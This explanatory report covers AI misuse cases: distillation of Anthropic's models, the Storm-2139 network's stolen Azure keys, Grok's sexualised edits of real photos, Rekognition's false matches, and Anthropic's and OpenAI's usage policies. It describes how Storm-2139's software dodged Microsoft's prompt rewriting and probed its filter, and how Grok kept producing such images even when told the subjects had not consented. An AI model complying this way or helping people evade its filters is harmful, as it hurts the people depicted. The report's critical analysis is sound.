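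Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, gives the fullest reply. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the state-run Global Times, he calls distillation a common technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. SenseTime was later among the companies named in Anthropic's September report.

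Distillation is common, as Tian says and Anthropic agrees, but that does not excuse false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were for. A company that opened one account in its own name, paid for every answer and trained a rival model on them would break its contract. Even so, "theft" seems too strong a word, because the supplier would still have its model and would have received the price it asked. AI companies also trained their own models on a great deal of writing without the writers' permission, which makes it awkward for them to claim that learning from someone's output is stealing.

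The economic complaint is more persuasive. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) treats the problem as free riding, in which one company pays for the research and another gets part of the benefit but pays only for the answers. If copying is cheap enough, companies have less reason to fund the research. But customers gain from cheaper models, and competitors in most industries study one another's products.

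How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how far China's AI sector depends on distillation. A count of exchanges shows how much a company collected, but not how much its model improved or how well it would have done without those exchanges. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. If Chinese progress comes from copying, rapid progress is not evidence that the limits have failed.

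OpenAI and Anthropic justify their restrictions partly on safety grounds, because a copy may have the original's skills without its safeguards. The risk is greatest when the copier publishes the model for anyone to download, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, since nobody can then monitor its users or close their accounts. But an equally capable downloadable model would be just as dangerous if its maker had trained it without copying anyone. Stopping distillation could delay such models, perhaps long enough to prepare for them, but companies could still build and release them.

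## Sexual images made with stolen keys and with an open service

Unlike distillation, which mainly hurts the supplier, sexual images of real people hurt the person shown, who may never have used the service. In 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 made such images by stealing access to Microsoft's AI services and getting past the filters. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X got Grok, the AI model built into X, to undress people in photographs just by asking.

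### Selling access with other people's keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that several customers' access keys were being used to make images that its rules forbid. The keys were for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Thieves had taken them from companies, some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and were using them to make the images with DALL·E, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions.

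Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and supplied it to others at various prices, and users made the images. Many were sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft has not named the celebrities, and it kept the images and prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them further.

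The group got past the login with stolen keys, but Microsoft also had classifiers that checked requests and images for sexual content, and a safeguard that rewrote risky requests, including those about public figures. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group's software tried to prevent the rewriting and told users when the filter had rejected a request, which helped them learn what it would let through. Users made thousands of harmful images. Three of the seven users Microsoft sued do not appear to have made anything forbidden, so they may just have wanted cheap access.

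These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil suit. The company also has a reason to stress the group's sophistication, since the images got through its filters.

### Why a stolen key defeats identity checks

Microsoft offered Azure OpenAI only to customers who met its criteria and gave their name, location and contact details. But a supplier makes such checks only when it accepts a customer. After that, anyone with a valid key can send requests. Because the real customer has already passed the check, a thief with that customer's key doesn't need a cover story, unlike the spies who used Claude, who had to pretend they worked at a security firm.

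The customer whose key was stolen pays for the thief's requests. CISO2CISO cites researchers who estimate that this kind of theft could cost a victim more than $100,000.

The customer whose key was stolen also comes under suspicion. Microsoft's contract makes customers responsible for what their end users do. When Microsoft's staff confirm abuse, they email the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain but may lose access if the abuse continues. A company could first learn that its key had been stolen from a message accusing it of making pornography. It would then have to show that someone else had sent the requests, and a suspension would also shut down any legitimate product it had built on the model.

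A key also gives whoever steals it the customer's privileges. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen the filters or turn off abuse monitoring, and it does not store requests from those who turn monitoring off. A key from one of these customers would be especially useful to a thief.

Keys often leak because programmers leave them in code they publish, where thieves can search for them automatically. Microsoft says Storm-2139 used credentials exposed in public sources, though it doesn't know how the group got every key. It advises customers to change their keys regularly or switch to a login tied to an identity. But keys were still the default for most Azure services when Microsoft filed the complaint, so customers were only partly to blame. The theft of credentials has continued, and *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers collecting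 them from exposed AI systems.

### The lawsuit

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia under laws against computer intrusion and racketeering, among others. The court quickly allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025 (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024).

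Some members responded to the seizure by posting personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. In one email, a member claimed that a single reseller had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published this figure but did not confirm it.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

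The case seems to have produced little since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations with entries up to June 2026, includes the seizure of the group's domains but no judgment or arrests. It does include arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added similar news about Storm-2139. Microsoft says the suit strongly deterred the group's members, but their quarrels show only that it frightened some of them, not that they stopped.

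### Undressing people on request

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users could ask Grok in a few plain words to remove a woman's clothes, SpaceDaily reports. Elon Musk, who owns X and founded Grok's maker, xAI, joined in at first. He reposted generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

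DALL·E worked from descriptions, which may help explain why Storm-2139's users chose celebrities, since a model is more likely to be able to reproduce a famous face. Grok worked from a photograph, so people could use it to digitally undress anyone whose picture was online. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes victims, including politicians and reportedly minors, whose ordinary online photos were enough to make such images.

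The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated the scale from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. With the help of AI, the researchers classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which gives

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million.

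In the same way, they estimated that 23,000 sexualised images appeared to show children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the overall rate at 190 images a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made 10,000 in less than an hour.

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance could easily move it by a fifth, to anywhere between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but this is an estimate and the true number could be lower.

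Errors of judgement may affect the estimate more than chance does. Someone had to decide what counts as sexualised and who looks under 18, and an image alone does not show whether the person in it agreed. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate, covering only images of women, that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery. Both totals are very large, but they cover different periods and so are not directly comparable.

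### What X restricted, and what still worked

On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images, and payment records can help identify offenders. But the restriction did not protect the people in the photographs from subscribers, who could still request the same edits.

On 14 January, X added technical limits on using Grok to undress people in images. It said Grok would stop doing this to real people in places where it is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A rule that depends on the user's location gives little protection to the victim, who may live elsewhere. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people.

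Reuters told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented, and Grok still produced sexualised images of them, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a worse failure than missing a disguised request, because Reuters had given Grok the fact that should have led it to refuse.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. The harm to a woman in such an image continues as long as people can see it, though hosting old images does not prove that Grok would make new ones.

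### Eleven months of investigations

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform has to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and images of child sexual abuse, and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it. The law firm Katten explains that the Act treats an AI image shared by a user on a platform like any other post. The Act doesn't cover some standalone chatbots, but it does cover those that can generate pornography.

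Ofcom welcomed the restrictions of 14 January and continued its investigation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

By October Ofcom had still not accused X of a breach. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had narrowed the case to illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from harmful material, without making a finding on them. Ofcom had found that some accounts could reach pornography without an age check. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom has grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it decides. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide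 revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block access to the site.

The European Commission was also still investigating X in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Its case concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

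The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for misleading blue ticks and other breaches unrelated to these images. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is supporting X's attempt to overturn that fine. The dispute could still affect the Grok case, because the US government wants the EU to enforce the Act less strictly. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy over the images to raise X's value, but have not proved it.

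The United States, India and Malaysia opened their own investigations in January. Several countries banned Grok. A ban protects people sooner than an investigation that takes a year, although it also cuts off users who did nothing wrong.

American plaintiffs have also sued. Vergnolle cites one claim that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails" and another that it trained Grok on images of child abuse. Both were still allegations in late 2026.

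Microsoft obtained a court order within weeks. The women and children in Grok's images have waited much longer, and the British and EU investigations of Grok had produced no decision after about eleven months. The comparison is not entirely fair to the regulators, because Microsoft's order was a temporary measure against people accused of stealing, and Ofcom has to give X a full chance to answer.

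### Could X have blocked the images?

Microsoft had banned sexually explicit images and built filters to block them. An ordinary customer who asked for one would normally have received an error message, so Storm-2139 had to get around the filters. On X, the undressing feature worked as soon as it was available.

Filters against weapons questions block mostly harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare. Grok's case was the reverse. Suppose a fairly crude filter had caught 90% of the sexualised images and wrongly blocked 5% of the others. Of the 4.6 million images in the CCDH's estimate, it would have stopped

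3,000,000 × 0.90 = 2.7 million sexualised images, and

1,600,000 × 0.05 = 80,000 others.

About 97% of the blocked images would have been sexualised. Some of those would have been harmless, such as an adult's picture of herself or a shop's picture of swimwear on a consenting model. Neither the filter nor X could tell which requests were acceptable, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it consented. Blocking a harmless image is the less serious mistake, because the shop can hire a photographer, whereas a woman cannot get back a picture that has spread across X.

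X could also have foreseen the demand without new research. Websites that make sexual deepfakes already existed, and Microsoft's lawsuit had shown a year earlier that people would pay for stolen access to make such images. Testers could have found the problem before launch by typing the obvious request. X introduced technical limits 16 days after the launch, so it could presumably have had at least those in place beforehand.

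### Responsibility of the user and the supplier

X's position in early January was that users are responsible for illegal content they make with Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety team announced such users would face consequences. This position is partly right, because the user chose the victim and asked for the image, and few people would blame the maker of a photo editor for what its customers do with it. Under Microsoft's contract, customers are also responsible for misuse.

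The comparison with a photo editor is weaker than it first seems. Faking a nude picture by hand takes skill and time, which limits how many people do it and how often. Grok made the pictures for its users, and its answers appeared on the same network where the victim's friends and colleagues might see them.

Punishing users also cannot keep up with production on this scale, and even a successful prosecution comes after the harm. An investigator who spent one minute on each of the 3 million images would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to review 11 days of output. Finding the users and proving what they intended would take additional time.

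Vergnolle blames Grok's design. She argues that the company removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Part of her evidence is a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Such a small team makes neglect plausible but is weak evidence of motive. Some of her other evidence comes from plaintiffs who have not yet proved their claims.

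However, a supplier can be at fault even without a bad motive. A user who makes a fake nude image of a classmate is responsible for that image, but the supplier is also responsible for offering the feature to millions of people when it could expect many of them to use it this way and could have blocked much of the abuse.

Microsoft bears some responsibility under this standard. Customers leak keys often enough that a supplier should plan for it, and requiring a login tied to a verified identity would have made Storm-2139's business much harder. It would not have protected the people in Grok's pictures, because the users who had Grok digitally undress them were logged in to their own accounts.

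## Face recognition sold to the police

Grok harmed people by making the pictures its users asked for, but face recognition can also harm people by misidentifying them, for example when police arrest someone who only looks like the suspect. Amazon sold a face recognition service, Rekognition, to American police until June 2020, when it announced a pause that still applies to criminal investigations.

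A customer uploads a collection of photographs to Rekognition, then submits a new picture. The service looks for similar faces in the collection and scores each one out of 100. Customers can set a threshold, and the service leaves out any face that scores below it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, uploaded 300,000 mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects*. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reports that the office was using the service up to 20 times a day by 2018.

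### The test on Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, spent $12.33 testing Rekognition in 2018. It built a collection of 25,000 arrest photos and searched it for each of the 535 members of Congress, using the default settings. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the service wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested.

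Rekognition had to make

535 × 25,000 ≈ 13.4 million comparisons,

so 28 false matches is an error rate of about 2 in a million. But each member was compared with 25,000 strangers, and the tiny risks added up. The share of members with a false match was

28 / 535 ≈ 5%.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The software falsely matched about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Some of the gap may have come from the arrest photos. If Black people were overrepresented in them, Black members had more potential lookalikes. The ACLU did not publish its test data, as Comparitech found when it tried to repeat the experiment, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap came from the photos and how much from the software. Either cause could lead police to suspect the wrong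 person, because they also search arrest photos.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%. It said 80% was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs, but police should use at least 95%. A day later it raised its advice to 99%. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* points out that a 2017 guide Amazon wrote with the Washington County sheriff's office used 85%.

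Amazon was right that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches. But the sheriff's office, the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged, told Gizmodo in early 2019 that it used no threshold. Deputies saw five possible matches for every search, however weak the matches were, and did not see the scores, according to Business Insider. Amazon had said it would suspend customers who used the service irresponsibly, but it told Gizmodo that ignoring the 99% advice did not count as irresponsible use. It declined to say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds.

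The sheriff's office had a reason to ignore the advice. One of its slides showed a correct match, scored at 96.03%, that a 99% threshold would have hidden. The office also said it treated results as leads and did not let investigators act on a lead alone.

### Why one error rate is not enough

The number of false matches depends on the size of the collection as well as the threshold. As in the example of police searching a million fingerprints, the expected number per search is the error rate times the number of other people on file. For an error rate f and N photos of other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, if the comparisons are independent. Here is what the error rate from the Congress test would mean for larger collections:

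| Photos searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (the ACLU's test) | 0.05 | 5% |
| 300,000 (Washington County) | 0.63 | 47% |
| 10 million | 21 | Nearly 100% |

To get only one false match in 1,000 searches of the sheriff's collection, Rekognition would need an error rate of about 1 in 300 million per comparison, roughly 600 times lower than in the test. A threshold that works for a small town's collection may therefore be too low for a whole country's.

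Without a threshold, a search can return innocent people even when the collection is small. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) treats a search with a threshold of zero as "investigation", in which the system returns the closest faces and leaves the decision to a person. Such a search returns somebody even if the suspect is not in the collection. Twenty searches a day with five results each would give deputies 100 faces. Unless the same person appeared more than once, at least 80 of those faces would belong to people innocent of the crime in question.

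Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next, so the same service with the same settings could be suitable for one use and unsuitable for another. In the search for a missing child, for which Amazon's guidance allowed lower thresholds, a false lead may just mean that an officer makes an unnecessary phone call. If the police go straight from a false lead to an arrest warrant, someone can spend months in jail.

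### Unequal error rates

Much of the early concern about bias came from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft responded by improving their systems.

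A follow-up study in January 2019 found that Rekognition also did worse on women of colour. Amazon called this misleading, and Wood (2019), in *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, replied that facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, is a separate tool from facial recognition, which matches one face with another. The distinction is sound, and a wrong guess about gender does not by itself make anyone a police suspect. Still, poor facial analysis results for one group were a good reason to test facial recognition.

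NIST did test matching later that year. Many of the algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, but the differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

Accuracy has improved a great deal. In NIST's July 2024 results, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, with a threshold that allowed a false match in 1 of every 1,000 searches (ID Tech, *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art*, 2024). The Congress test had about 52 false matches per 1,000 searches, though the photos and collections differed. By August 2026 the leading companies were closer in accuracy (Singal, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, 2026). But September's tests of one-to-one matching still showed differences between demographic groups (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1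 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

These laboratory results, even for the best algorithm, don't measure how often police identify the wrong person. A police force may run an older algorithm on a blurred frame from a shop camera, and an officer may choose from a list of candidates with no similarity threshold.

### Wrongful arrests

In July 2025 US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She alleges that the police treated a face recognition result as enough to arrest her, without other evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

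Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit over a face recognition match proceed and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has yet to decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

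CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in recent years. That is a small number if police run many thousands of searches, but it includes only known cases. It would leave out anyone who pleaded guilty or never learned that facial recognition led to their arrest. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that another lawsuit, in Reno, Nevada, raises questions about police training and reliance on a private security system.

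Florence's police, like the sheriff in Oregon, had a rule that a match was only a lead. According to Osorio's complaint, the detective broke it. An officer who follows the rule can still check a match badly. The system picks out the person in the collection who looks most like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two photos will naturally see a resemblance. A witness shown the same photo may make the same mistake. Corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as phone records or, in Osorio's case, evidence of where he was.

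### The suppliers withdraw

In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, during an arrest, and protests spread across the United States. In June IBM announced that it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until there were regulations, according to AI Business (2021). Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules, but Congress passed nothing significant. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

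The moratorium is still in force, but it is narrower than it first appeared. The current terms of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, apply it to police departments that use face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" more broadly. If a match could affect someone's civil liberties, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before anyone acts on the match. The agency must also tell the public how it uses face recognition. Whether the terms forbid a use or allow it on these conditions therefore depends largely on whether the agency counts as a police department.

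The scope of Amazon's moratorium on police use came into question in January 2024, when the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the moratorium had always been limited to police departments' criminal investigations and that the service has many features unrelated to faces. The FBI would not say which features it used. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the original announcement had said only "police use", and that the limit to criminal investigations appeared in archived copies of the terms about two weeks later. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*, a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies this.

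In June 2022, Microsoft further limited its face recognition by requiring customers to apply for access and explain what they wanted it for. It also retired the features meant to infer people's emotions from their faces. A higher threshold could not have fixed those features, because scientists do not agree on what emotions are or on whether faces reliably reveal them.

Police could buy face recognition elsewhere. Gresham, a city near Washington County, had already bought a similar system from another company in April 2018, and the recent lawsuits show that police kept using the technology after the big suppliers withdrew. A supplier that withdraws can also no longer impose conditions on police, but Amazon lost little because it had not enforced its own advice on thresholds.

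Local governments could do more, because a ban on government use of face recognition applies whoever the supplier is. Nearly 20 American cities and towns had passed such bans by 2021, according to Crockford. Kimery (2026) reports in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that members of Congress revived a bill in September 2026 that would require federal agencies to get explicit approval from Congress before using biometric surveillance systems.

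### If the errors disappeared

Better accuracy weakens the case against using face recognition to find a particular suspect. A reliable system would lead police to fewer innocent people, and it might clear someone an eyewitness had wrongly accused. But it would also make everyone else easier to watch. Snow warned that people could lose their freedom because of an identification, "whether accurate or not". Amazon had advertised that Rekognition could identify up to 100 faces in one image and track people in real time through surveillance cameras.

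Suppose police film a march of 10,000 people and compare their faces with 10 million driving-licence photos. At the error rate in the Congress test, each marcher would match about 21 strangers, and the resulting list would be nearly useless. A system that missed only 0.15% of people would find the right photo for 9,985 of the marchers. Street cameras would probably do worse, but they are improving too. Police have had large photo collections to search for years. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, an older study, found that police networks already covered more than 117 million American adults.

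People may stay away from a protest or a mosque if they expect the police to know that they were there. This can happen even if face recognition makes no errors, so limits are needed on whom the police may search for and who has to approve the search. AWS's terms forbid customers from using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person without an independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm. Amazon would have difficulty enforcing this rule because a photograph does not show whether a judge has approved the search.

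## What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid, and how they enforce it

Anthropic and OpenAI sell general-purpose models that can plan a lesson, rank job applicants or help design a missile, so their usage policies have to address far more uses than Amazon's face recognition terms, which cover one kind of tool. Anthropic's new policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November.

Anthropic's policy has 17 pages and 15 sections of prohibitions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). OpenAI's is much shorter and leaves more to the reader's judgement. Both companies describe many of the changes as clarifications. The changes still matter to developers because a customer or a company's own lawyers can now point to the explicit wording (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claudes neue Usage Policy*).

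### Forbidden, conditional and approved uses

Both companies forbid some uses for every customer, such as making sexual images of children. They allow other uses under certain conditions. For example, a lender may use Claude to assess loan applications if a qualified person reviews each assessment and the applicants know that AI was involved.

A few uses need the supplier's approval first. OpenAI requires approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and for businesses that give others direct access to its models. OpenAI can also grant a partner an exception to other rules after reviewing who the partner is, what it plans to do and which safeguards it has. At Anthropic, vetted security testers and biologists can apply for looser filters, and some government customers can negotiate their own terms.

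The two policies treat several subjects differently:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Forbids designing, making or testing them, and trading them illegally | Forbids developing, obtaining or using them | OpenAI's wording also covers lawful purchases |
| Surveillance | Forbids tracking people without their consent, live or in stored data | Forbids monitoring or profiling people's private data without authorisation, and live biometric identification in public | Anthropic also explicitly forbids building tools for it |
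| Criminal justice | Forbids making or suggesting decisions such as arrests, charges and sentences | Requires approval for any law enforcement use | Anthropic lets police do legal research without approval |
| Elections | Forbids deceiving voters and disrupting votes | Forbids political campaigning and lobbying as well as interference | Anthropic allows honest campaigning |
| Medical and legal advice | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Requires a licensed professional's involvement if the advice needs a licence | Only Anthropic requires disclosure to the individual |
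| Credit and hiring | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Requires human review of high-stakes actions | OpenAI does not define who may review |
| Sexual content | Forbids all explicit content | Forbids non-consensual content, sexual violence and anything that sexualises under-18s | OpenAI has no general ban on explicit content for adults |

Anthropic's rules apply to how a customer uses Claude, not to the customer's industry, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude to run its payroll but not to work on its missiles. A customer is also responsible for what its agents do through browsers and other tools, so it can't excuse a breach by saying the agent acted on its own.

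Anthropic wrote some of the new wording in response to influence operations it had found. According to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company combined its scattered rules on fake accounts and news sites into one section. The section also forbids planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to find, for instance through a network of sites that falsely confirm each other's claims.

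The surveillance rules now mention "previously collected data" and tools built for forbidden surveillance. The consultant in Mali who built a monitoring platform with Claude would clearly have broken them. So would an employer that searched old chat messages to track individual workers without their consent. The rules still allow analysis of anonymous data and fraud checks that the account holder has agreed to.

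On 8 December Anthropic also banned using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The filters that enforce this ban apply even to vetted security testers, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. They may block some harmless work in number theory, though Anthropic expects them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model.

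### Eleven areas where a person must review the answer

Anthropic's conditions apply when Claude makes a recommendation about a particular person in any of these areas:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights; preparing documents for them to file |
| Medical | Diagnosing an illness; changing a dose |
| Finance | Recommending specific investments; preparing a tax return |
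| Credit | Approving a loan; setting its interest rate |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening candidates; setting shifts; dismissing a worker |
| Education and credentials | Admitting students; grading an exam that decides graduation |
| Healthcare access | Ordering a waiting list; ending a treatment |
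| Public benefits and services | Deciding who gets a benefit, and how much |
| Legal status and adjudication | Deciding an asylum claim; recommending the outcome of a civil case |

A qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches the individual or takes effect. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. They must review the recommendation "meaningfully" and have the authority to change it, so a clerk who is only allowed to click "confirm" would not qualify. The reviewer remains responsible for the result.

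The review must happen before a patient reads the output. A doctor can check a draft letter in time, but can't realistically check every reply in a live conversation, so a company can't use Claude to diagnose its users on the spot. It can offer a chatbot that explains how diabetes works, because general information is exempt, or one that helps a patient understand a doctor's diagnosis.

The customer must also tell the individual clearly that it used AI, though it need not name Claude. This gives someone who has lost a job or a loan a reason to ask for a review. But Anthropic doesn't require the customer to explain the decision or hear an appeal, so the person may get neither unless the law requires it.

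Anthropic waives the human review for a few decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit. An insurer may let Claude pay claims in full without review, but someone must check every refusal and partial payment. Loans are not among these exceptions, which makes sense because approving a loan that the borrower cannot repay can hurt the borrower too.

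Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) said that the previous version's requirements covered only consumer-facing outputs, so an employer could have argued that they did not apply to a ranking seen only by its own hiring staff. The new policy covers the screening and ranking of candidates regardless of who reads the output.

OpenAI's list is broader and includes migration, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products, but its conditions are much less detailed. OpenAI forbids customers to automate "high-stakes actions" in these areas without human review. It does not say what the reviewer has to know, or whether a glance is enough.

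### Safety limits outside the model

A new set of conditions in Anthropic's policy covers machines that can hurt people. It applies when equipment acts on Claude's output without a person's approval and can do one of six things:

- move a vehicle, drone or robot where people may be present
- apply force that could injure someone, as a press or a lift can
- control dangerous heat, pressure, electricity, radiation or chemicals
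- act on the body, for example by adjusting a drug dose
- control alarms, emergency stops or locks that could trap someone
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure workers or the public

A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person steps in or the connection to Claude fails, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state. Limits on speed, force, dose and the like must work independently of the model.

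A warehouse might connect Claude to a cart with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. The cart's motor controller has to cap the speed, because Claude could make a mistake or follow an injected command even if its instructions include the limit. Without an automatic stop, a cart moving at the limit would travel another five metres if it lost its connection for five seconds, far enough to hit someone.

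Unlike human review, this condition still works when the model is wrong and nobody is paying attention. But it depends on the customer installing the controller, and Anthropic cannot tell from the text that passes through its service whether the customer has done so.

Household devices are exempt if, within their built-in limits, they can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Code for a machine is also exempt if a qualified person checks the code before anyone runs it.

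### One tenant-screening tool, three answers

Small changes to a product can change which rules apply. For example, a company might build a tool on Claude to help letting agents choose tenants.

In one version, the tool searches applicants' social media accounts without telling them and rates how trustworthy they seem. Anthropic forbids this even if a person checks every rating. It also forbids a version that marks people down for their religion.

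The company then drops the social media search. Claude instead reads application forms, payslips and references, and ranks the applicants. This is a conditional use, so an experienced letting agent must review the ranking and be free to change it, and applicants must be told that the agent uses AI.

The quality of the review depends largely on how much time the agent has. An agent who receives 160 applications in an eight-hour day can spend

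8 × 60 / 160 = 3 minutes on each.

That may be enough to check a payslip, but the agent could easily miss that Claude has misread a reference. Although Anthropic sets no minimum review time, an agent who reads the top ten applications and rejects the other 150 unread has not reviewed those rejections.

An exempt version could apply a fixed rule, such as a yearly income of at least 30 times the monthly rent. For a flat that costs £1,200 a month, the cut-off is £36,000. Claude copies the income from the form, and ordinary software compares it with the cut-off. The exemption requires the model to make no judgement about the individual, so it would not apply if Claude had to decide which of a freelancer's irregular payments count as income.

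Anthropic also exempts internal summaries, and letters that carry out a decision a person has already made. But a summary can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. If it leaves out a strong reference, the applicant can lose the flat, just as they can if they are ranked low. A fixed rule may also be unfair, or illegal under local housing law, even if Claude makes no judgement.

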